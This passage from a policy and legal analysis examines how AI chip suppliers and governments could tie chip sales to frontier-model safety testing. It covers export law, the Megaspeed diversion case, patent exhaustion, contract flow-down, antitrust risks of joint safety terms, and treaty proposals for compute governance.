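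A buyer that disliked a safety condition would struggle to challenge it in court. Congress exempted BIS's decisions under the 2018 law from the usual statute on court review of agencies, and BIS issued the January rule without seeking public comment. According to Dong, a court can still intervene if BIS plainly breaks a specific prohibition, such as the ban on fees, or violates the Constitution. No such prohibition seems to rule out safety tests. BIS would therefore have far more freedom than ASML, which would have to defend the same condition under European competition law.

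The law's main limitation is that it covers only exports. OpenAI and Anthropic could train models in American data centres without an export licence, so a condition under this law would bind a developer in Abu Dhabi but not one in San Francisco. Foreign buyers would reasonably call this discrimination. Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the same tests in the United States.

### When the buyer can say no

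Chinese companies seem to have wanted the H200, since exporters asked to sell them 3.4 million chips, but the Chinese government was reluctant. A supplier can lose a sale because the developer's government objects, even if the developer would accept the terms.

China wanted to build up its own chip industry and would probably have limited imports even if the United States had attached no conditions, so its reluctance can't be attributed to the American terms alone. The terms did give it another reason for caution, because they required Chinese companies to tell the US government who would use the chips remotely.

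The offer was also less attractive because the H200 belongs to a generation that Nvidia has already replaced, and Chinese companies could use domestic chips or rent better ones abroad. The November rule makes renting harder, which could make a licence more valuable and give the US government more bargaining power, but it could also push Chinese developers further towards Huawei. A developer in Europe has fewer alternatives and no government telling it to avoid American chips, so it would be more likely to accept a safety condition.

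The US government could make its offer more attractive by promising reliable supply. Its rules for Nvidia's sales to China changed three times between April 2025 and January 2026. Even a buyer that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review, so it has good reason to keep looking for another supplier. A FRAND promise that guaranteed several years of chips to developers that passed a published safety test would give them much more reason to take the test. The United States is unlikely to make that promise to Chinese companies, but it could make it to buyers in India or the Gulf.

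## Megaspeed and the resale problem: whether terms reach the final user

A safety condition set far up the supply chain binds a developer only if every company in between passes it on. At each sale, the seller can leave the condition out to please a customer, and the customer can lie about who will use the chips.

Nvidia had a version of this problem with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The rules at stake were American export controls, but Nvidia needed to know the same things as any supplier with a safety condition: where its chips were, who was using them and what it could do about a violation.

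### How Nvidia came to block a customer

Nvidia took Megaspeed on as a customer in 2023. In December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two congressional committees that the initial review had found no "red flags" in Megaspeed's lack of revenue or its ownership, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips over two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, that would pay for 160,000 accelerators.

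The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, according to a joint statement from Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026). In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

Nvidia started its own post-delivery checks that year, shortly before The New York Times asked in October whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. When Nvidia couldn't inspect a site in Malaysia, Teter ordered sales to stop. According to ABC News, Teter said Malaysia's government blocked the visit, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) says Megaspeed refused access.

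The date of the block is also unclear. Teter put it in October 2025, but the joint statement dates it to June. If June is right, Nvidia acted a month after the government asked for its records, and probably not because of its own inspections. If October is right, Nvidia waited about four months after American agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive.

No government list required the block on either date. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List until November 2026. Companies on the list cannot buy American technology without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" of diversion, without saying that any had occurred.

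### What remains alleged

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Teter said he still didn't know of any diversion. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Singapore's police have been investigating since February 2025 whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. A year later they concluded they had too little evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

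Leadership of the American inquiry passed from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Teter told the Commerce agents by email in August 2025 that a senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, had allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Teter. Some officials feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause and says only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection. The Justice Department's criminal investigation is still open.

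### What Nvidia could see and what it did about it

Nvidia usually knows which companies buy its chips from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, but it may not know who those companies' customers are, and it knows even less about the customers of cloud companies, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). AI developers are often cloud customers. Export licences for the H200 require customer screening, but Teter, the Nvidia lawyer, knew of no check inside China on who was using the delivered chips.

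Teter compared the chips to trucks, which Toyota can't trace after it sells them. The comparison is fair for a single chip, but a developer needs many thousands of accelerators in a few buildings that use a lot of electricity, and those are much easier to find than a truck. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated 50 missing Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Ignoring losses of that size could be dangerous for export control, because smugglers can build a large stock from small thefts. It would matter less for a safety condition that covered only frontier training, since 50 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

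Nvidia is introducing tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and more than 100,000 chips are enrolled. Megaspeed alone could have bought more chips than that with $4.8 billion. The software also doesn't work well with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

Nvidia's willingness to act is harder to judge. Nvidia gave up a very large customer though no law required it to, which suggests that a supplier will sometimes enforce a rule at its own expense. But it didn't tell the US government about the block or automatically tell the server makers. It may never have told those that sell in Southeast Asia, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). A server maker that hadn't heard of the block could have kept supplying Megaspeed for another year without breaking any Entity List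 rule.

Nvidia also had reasons to treat Megaspeed leniently. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang that began in the second half of 2024, when her company was a customer. Teter testified that Jensen Huang did not resist the block. But Teter had told Megaspeed's lawyer about his own conversations with Commerce officials, according to the committee. A regulator would normally have rules against such conflicts of interest, and a private supplier doing a regulator's job would need them too.

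DayOne, a data-centre operator that leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, also waited for the government to act. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DayOne began telling lenders on 24 November 2026 that it was ending the contract, just after the Entity List decision. DayOne could enforce terms more easily than Nvidia because a landlord can see how much power a tenant uses and can cut it off. But it apparently had no reason to act until Megaspeed was on an official list.

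### Why patents don't follow the chip

US patent law does not let a supplier attach a condition to the chip itself, although its job would be much easier if it could. A patent owner can usually sue anyone who uses its invention without permission, even if they have no contract with it. But if Nvidia sold a chip on condition that nobody use it to train an untested frontier model, it could not sue for patent infringement when a developer broke that condition, whether or not the chip had been resold. The Supreme Court ruled out such suits in two cases on patent exhaustion, the rule that Qualcomm avoided by requiring a separate licence.

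In *Quanta v LG* (2008), LG Electronics had licensed Intel to make and sell chips using LG's patents. LG still wanted computer makers to pay, so a separate agreement required Intel to warn its customers that the licence didn't cover computers that combined Intel's chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a Taiwanese computer maker, received the warning but combined them anyway, because a processor needs memory to work. LG sued Quanta, and the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against LG. It found that the chips embodied the essential features of LG's inventions and that the licence let Intel sell them without restriction. LG's patent rights in each chip therefore ended when Intel sold it, despite the warning.

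The ruling left some doubt about whether a patent owner could keep its patent rights in a product by selling it under an express restriction. *Impression Products v Lexmark* (2017) settled the question. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount of about 20% to customers who promised to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products and other companies acquired the empties, then refilled and resold them. The Court accepted that the customers' promise might be enforceable as a contract, but held that Lexmark had no patent rights left in a cartridge it had sold, whatever the contract said. It applied the same rule to cartridges Lexmark had sold abroad, so an American chip supplier couldn't avoid exhaustion by selling in Taiwan.

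Lexmark could still sue the customers who broke their promise, but there were many of them and it wanted them to keep buying cartridges. A chip supplier would have fewer customers to sue, but it would risk losing even more by suing them.

A patent owner keeps more control when it licenses a company to make a product instead of selling the product itself. Arm, which licenses chip blueprints, could for example allow a chip designer to sell only to buyers who had accepted a safety condition, and a sale to anyone else would probably infringe Arm's patents. But once an approved buyer had its chips, Arm couldn't use those patents to control what the buyer did with them or to punish it for skipping a test.

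### Whom a contract can reach

After a sale, the supplier has to rely mainly on contract law, which normally lets it sue only the company that signed. A flow-down clause can extend that right a little. If every contract in the chain says that the original supplier may enforce the safety condition, English law lets the supplier sue the developer directly, and American law often does too. But if the last seller, such as a cloud company, left the clause out, the developer never agreed to the condition and so hasn't breached it.

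The supplier may also have a claim against someone who knowingly persuades another company to break its contract with the supplier. A developer could be liable on this basis if it talked a cloud company into dropping a clause the company was obliged to include, but not if it rented the chips without knowing about the clause.

Even a successful claim might bring in almost nothing, because courts usually award damages for what the claimant lost, and ASML loses no money when a developer releases an untested model. The contract could instead set a fixed payment for each breach, but courts refuse to enforce sums they regard as penalties. English courts are fairly willing to enforce fixed payments. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although he cost the operator nothing, because the operator had a legitimate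 interest in keeping spaces available. A supplier could argue that it has a similar interest in preventing an AI accident. American courts more often ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss, which would be very hard to show for a skipped safety test.

### One clause through four contracts

Suppose ASML's testing clause passes from TSMC to Nvidia, then to a cloud company and finally to a developer. The developer must let an approved laboratory test any frontier model before release. A breach by TSMC, Nvidia or the cloud company would probably mean leaving the clause out of the next contract or ignoring a customer's violation of it, while a breach by the developer would probably mean skipping the test.

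| Contract | Who can detect a breach | Who can sue | Main remedy | What the buyer gains from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC | ASML, if it can audit TSMC's contracts | ASML | Fixed payment, withheld upgrades | TSMC avoids a dispute with its biggest customers |
| TSMC and Nvidia | TSMC, if it can audit Nvidia's contracts | TSMC, and ASML if named | Fixed payment, less production capacity | Nvidia sells to buyers that reject the clause |
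| Nvidia and cloud company | Nvidia, through audits and tracking software | Nvidia, and earlier suppliers if named | Fixed payment, no new chips | Cloud company attracts developers that dislike testing |
| Cloud company and developer | Cloud company, with help from the laboratory | Cloud company, and earlier suppliers if named | Suspended access | Developer releases its model sooner and saves the cost of the test |

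ASML, which wants the clause, is at the opposite end of the supply chain from the cloud company, which can detect a breach. ASML would learn of a skipped test from the news, if at all. The cloud company can see that a developer has run thousands of accelerators for months, and can ask whether it has tested the resulting model. But the cloud company earns money from the developer and has no direct obligation to ASML. At an assumed $3 an hour per accelerator, a developer using 100,000 of them all year pays about $2.6 billion. In a shortage, the cloud company could soon rent them to someone else, so enforcing the clause would cost it much less than that. When chips are plentiful, that revenue would be harder to replace, so the company would have good reason to ignore a breach.

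Each sale also adds a chance of failure. If each of the four sellers had an 80% chance of including and enforcing the clause, all four would do so about 41% of the time. Adding a server maker between Nvidia and the cloud company would lower this to 33%. The true odds could be worse, because a company that sees its supplier ignoring the clause is likely to ignore it too.

TSMC could also argue that the chips came from machines it bought before the clause existed. ASML could prevent this by making the clause cover all of TSMC's advanced accelerators, whichever machine printed them. But the clause would then have even less connection to the machine being sold, and that weak connection is already its main problem under European competition law.

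### Starting closer to the developer

If the chip designer set the condition, the clause would pass through only two contracts, and on the same assumption it would work 64% of the time. Nvidia could do better by contracting with developers through its software. Developers who train models on its chips normally use its drivers and CUDA, and must accept a licence for them even when a cloud company owns the chips. Nvidia has restricted use this way before, changing the driver licence for its cheaper gaming cards in late 2017 to ban their use in data centres, except for blockchain work.

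A software licence avoids the problem in *Lexmark* because Nvidia doesn't sell the software. Nvidia could sue for breach of contract, but perhaps not for copyright infringement. In *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), a US appeal court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something copyright controls, such as copying. Skipping a safety test doesn't obviously qualify. The licence would also do little to stop a developer that used Google's accelerators or was willing to lie.

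The best place for a testing clause is the contract between a cloud company and a developer. The cloud company needs only that one contract, and because it still owns the chips, the developer can't resell them. It can also suspend the developer within minutes without going to court. The main weakness is that a developer can move to a less demanding cloud company or buy its own chips, as xAI has done. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have large interests in some of the developers they would be supervising.

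Withholding software updates and servicing is a less promising way to enforce a condition on developers. ASML's machines need its engineers, but an accelerator can run for months without help from Nvidia. Withholding new features would be a mild penalty. Withholding security fixes would hurt more, but it would be foolish because it could help hackers steal the weights of an untested model.

A developer would have more to fear from losing the next generation of chips. Nvidia could make this threat without tracing old chips, as long as it knew which developer had broken its promise. Because Nvidia aims to release a new generation every year, a developer that expected to keep competing would feel the loss fairly soon. But the penalty would come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, and it wouldn't deter a front company that planned to disappear after one purchase.

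Refusing to sell a developer new chips would also fail if the developer could get them from someone else. Nvidia would have to give its list of refused customers to every server maker and cloud company it supplies, which it didn't automatically do with Megaspeed, and require them to refuse those customers too. The developer might then turn to AMD or Google. They could also refuse, but an agreement among competitors to do so could look like an illegal boycott.

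## The 2026 slowdown lawsuit: when several firms set safety terms together

A chipmaker that dislikes ASML's terms cannot buy an EUV machine from anyone else. But a memory maker, chip designer or cloud company that set a safety condition alone could lose customers to its competitors. Those competitors may have no spare supply during a shortage, but they could take the customers once it ended. A safety condition in these markets would probably last only if competing suppliers all imposed it.

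American law gives a company acting alone a lot of freedom to choose its customers, as Intel's dispute with Intergraph showed, but it is much stricter with competitors who act together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four leading AI developers, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

### What the subscribers allege

The dispute began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this even if others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged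 that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

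On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

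The subscribers complain that competitors chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Even on their theory, one supplier could adopt a safety condition alone, and a government could order all suppliers to adopt one.

The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. The subscribers first have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support don't clearly amount to one. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult because nobody knows how good the chatbots would have been without it.

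### The memory makers' record

The appeals court that covers California considered similar evidence in 2022. Buyers had accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly limiting the supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, while prices rose steeply from 2016 to 2018. The buyers relied partly on executives' public remarks about restraining supply. The court upheld the case's dismissal because each company could have had its own reasons to hold back production.

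The AI subscribers have better evidence because the AI leaders endorsed a proposal for competitors to slow down together, whereas the memory executives talked about their own companies' plans. But endorsing a proposal is not agreeing to carry it out, and Musk's three-word endorsement commits SpaceXAI to very little.

Memory makers have also run a proven cartel. Between 1998 and 2002, several of them fixed the DRAM prices they charged computer makers such as Dell. In the United States, Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix (now SK hynix) $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Some of their executives went to prison. Micron took part but avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators. The European Commission added fines of €331 million in 2010.

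Regulators would therefore look closely at any joint safety condition from these companies. To enforce it, the companies might want to compare which customers each had supplied, how much and when. A cartel needs the same information to catch members that secretly sell more than they agreed to. The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by having an independent body collect the information and tell each of them only whether a buyer had met the condition.

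### How the design changes the risk

American courts judge most agreements between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, developers would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and competitors would pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on what makes them pause:

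1. If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
2. If developers sign a contract with each other, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output.
3. If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.
4. If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

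A chokepoint supplier could take the auditor's place in the third design by putting the same clause into its contract with each developer. But a court can still find joint action when the contracts are separate. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toymakers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each toymaker had agreed on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. Nvidia could face a similar ruling if it told OpenAI that Google had signed a testing clause and would keep to it only if OpenAI signed too.

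Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that what makes a pause effective also helps prove that an agreement exists. Competitors need firm commitments, a way to check on each other and penalties for cheating, all of which leave evidence. The same is true of a joint safety condition. But a testing condition is easier to defend than a pause because it doesn't directly limit what anyone produces, and a developer that passes can release its model.

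### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said it would not have to take part in them. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Altman was probably right about outside evaluators, since OpenAI can admit them on its own, and Amodei was probably right about a shared limit on progress, since that would be an agreement between competitors.

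A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would offer only partial protection, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Full protection would require a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar agreement on AI would need far more government involvement than Amodei proposed.

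It would also need political support, which is scarce. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later described their request as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

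In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a politically mixed panel of antitrust experts also opposed a formal exemption for competitors that slowed down for safety, but thought guidance would help. One suggested that the Justice Department issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Another thought a standards body could handle the problem under existing law. A third preferred regulating in advance, arguing that the big developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to protect the public.

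The Justice Department and the FTC are replacing their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In a comment to the agencies, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that they should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. A shared safety test could avoid all four problems, but an agreement to slow down would be hard to defend on output and innovation.

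### A boycott with flow-down clauses

A joint refusal to deal, or boycott, raises different problems from a pause. The most instructive precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). In the 1930s, American dressmakers objected to manufacturers that copied their designs and sold the copies for less. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs, so 176 dressmakers organised a boycott through the Fashion Originators' Guild. The opinion describes how the boycott worked, and almost every part of it would have a counterpart in a joint safety scheme.

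| Dress boycott | Joint safety scheme |
|---|---|
| Textile makers sold only to dressmakers who sold only to cooperating shops | Memory makers sell only to chip designers that pass on a testing clause |
| Red cards named the shops that members had to refuse | A shared list names developers that reject testing |
| The Guild sent people to search shops for copies | Auditors check who is using the chips |
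| Tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy | A panel decides whether a developer has complied |
| The Guild audited its members and fined those that broke the rules | Suppliers pay a penalty for serving a refused developer |

About 12,000 shops signed up, more than half only because Guild members threatened not to supply them. Most shops couldn't do without the Guild, whose members sold over 60% of women's clothes with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more.

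The Court ruled against the Guild, calling it an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals. The Guild had offered evidence that the boycott protected workers and consumers, but the Court saw no need to hear it. The boycott would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying. Suppliers therefore couldn't justify a similar boycott just by showing that a developer had broken a safety law. The European court took a similar view when it told Hilti to let the authorities deal with dangerous nails.

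In a later case, *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that the American Gas Association had refused its heater a seal of approval after safety testing, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. The maker alleged that the tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed without requiring proof of wider harm to the public. A chip supplier could avoid the worst of these problems by using published tests and a laboratory that no competitor controlled.

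The Court became more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops belonged to a buying cooperative, which expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court did not condemn the expulsion automatically, because such cooperatives usually lower costs. It said the per se rule was more likely to apply if the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competition. In the classic illegal boycotts, companies had cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers it needed, with no plausible gain in efficiency.

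The three memory makers control nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so a joint condition would have one feature of an illegal boycott. But the developers it excluded would mostly be indirect customers, not competitors, so a court today would probably apply the rule of reason. The big cloud companies would face greater legal risk if they set a joint condition, because they own stakes in some developers and Google competes directly with other developers.

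### Why danger is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, suppliers may not be able to defend a joint condition by arguing that untested models are dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It noted that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can seriously harm people. If danger were an excuse for limiting competition, companies in all these industries could use it.

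Eight years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to a joint refusal to supply customers. Dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies, which wanted the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that insurers might misread them and deny patients needed care. The Court used the rule of reason but still ruled against the dentists. It rejected the argument that customers should go without something because they might use it unwisely. A group of chip suppliers that refused to serve untested developers would be making a similar argument.

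Felstead thinks a court might make an exception for frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the transaction. That is a good reason to distinguish AI from building design, where the client can at least ask for a better engineer. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether judges agree.

The firms would do better to argue that a cheap test barely affects competition, as with a clause imposed by one supplier. The court may then never have to consider the safety benefits.

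### When competitors may share a standard

Competitors often agree on standards, including safety standards, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason. Congress confirmed that approach for standards bodies in laws passed in 1993 and 2004. A body that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual losses instead of triple damages. It must have open and balanced procedures, including a way to appeal. The 2004 law protects the body but not the companies that take part in it.

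Those procedures matter because companies have used safety standards to block competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic pipes lost by four votes. The Supreme Court let a maker of plastic pipes keep the damages it had won. One expert who answered the Chamber of Commerce warned about this kind of abuse. A safety test written by the largest AI developers could also favor the methods they already use.

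Suppliers could instead agree on hardware features. Belfield and Hua, writing on Verfassungsblog, suggest security features in AI accelerators, or secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a processor that protect data. They argue that companies can design such an agreement without raising competition concerns, but that a badly designed one could exclude newcomers. For example, if Nvidia and AMD chose a feature covered by their own patents and cloud companies then refused chips without it, a start-up couldn't sell its accelerators. Publishing an open specification and promising to license the patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms would largely solve that problem.

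The safest plan under American law is for an independent body to publish a test, and for each supplier to decide alone whether to require it. The suppliers wouldn't share a list of refused developers or punish a supplier that ignored the test. But the requirement would be much weaker, because any supplier could drop it to win a large order.

### Europe's sustainability agreements

European companies can't get the kind of waiver that Amodei wanted. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and companies have had to assess their own agreements since then. Constantin notes that the closest thing to a safe harbour for competitors' standards covers only sustainability. The Commission set it out in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A sustainability standard is unlikely to break competition law if it meets six conditions:

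1. The process is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Companies that don't want to take part don't have to comply.
3. Members may adopt stricter standards of their own.
4. Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Companies outside the process can use the standard on non-discriminatory terms.
6. The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members together have no more than 20% of any affected market.

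A voluntary testing standard for AI developers could meet all six conditions. The largest developers probably have more than 20% of the market between them, so they would have to rely on the test having little effect on price or quality. An agreement to slow down would probably not meet the conditions, because it would hold back the quality of the models. Memory makers that forced a test on developers would have trouble meeting the second condition.

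It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly enough to cover human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as the climate. Preventing AI-assisted attacks on power grids or hospitals might qualify on a generous reading, but the companies would take a risk by relying on that reading without asking the Commission for informal guidance.

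An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be legal if consumers get a fair share of its benefits and those benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Under the guidelines, a benefit to the public, such as cleaner air, can count if the people who gain from it largely overlap with the consumers. Chatbot users would also be safer if testing prevented an AI-assisted pandemic. European law therefore seems to leave more room for a safety argument than *Professional Engineers* does, although the companies would have to prove that the benefit was real and that a milder restriction couldn't achieve it.

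The guidelines also generally allow competitors to share a database of suppliers or distributors with good or bad sustainability records, as long as nobody has to boycott the bad ones. If the Commission accepted the same approach for AI safety, memory makers could pay an independent body to publish which developers had tested their models. Each memory maker would then decide for itself whom to supply.

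## Proposals to supply chips only to those who accept safety rules

A government that orders suppliers to apply a safety condition spares them the antitrust risk of agreeing on one among themselves. The best-developed proposals for tying chips to AI safety use this approach. States would decide who may have the chips, rather than suppliers setting conditions in their own terms of sale.

### Safety rules for importing countries

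*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agency for AI would check how each country regulates its frontier developers. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country that failed the check until it complied.

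The agreement would need only a few active members, because the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would begin with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield also describes a domestic version, in which a government wouldn't let a developer accumulate enough chips for a frontier model unless the developer accepted oversight. That is closer to a safety condition as defined here, because the developer itself has to comply.

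Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would build the condition into the chip. Manufacturers would add a tamper-resistant module and gain access to more export markets in return. The module would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities but keep running. Because the module is part of the chip, the condition would still apply after resale, which neither a contract nor a patent can guarantee. But the initial rules only make training visible, without requiring model testing or restricting what anyone can train.

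The module is also some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them fully, and that they would take another four years to spread widely enough.

The strictest plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. The United States and China would run the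 treaty together, each with a veto.

Under Article VI of the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while non-members would normally be refused. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, and even a sale between members would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that bought EUV machines, built a factory and then left the treaty could make chips for much longer. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to join. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

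| Proposal | Who sets the condition | Who must meet it | What it requires | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-exporting states, advised by an international agency | Importing states | Certified regulation of frontier AI, and chip tracking | No large chip imports until the state complies |
| Safety-conditioned exports | Exporting governments | Chipmakers, then whoever runs the chips | A module that records large training runs and checks in | The chip loses some capabilities |
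| Draft superintelligence treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Member states | Limits on training and research, with monitored data centres | Pressure such as sanctions, and if necessary action to disrupt the work |

None of these plans will take effect soon. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. A smaller programme has operated since 2007, when the United States began letting approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the companies agree to monitoring and to limits on how they use the goods. Gomes cites this programme as a precedent for conditional access. A government could offer similar approval to developers that passed a safety test, and the prospect of dependable supply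 might persuade them more effectively than a threat would.

### The threat of missing the next chip

Belfield's plan relies on the same threat that a private supplier would: a developer that loses access to new chips falls behind its competitors.

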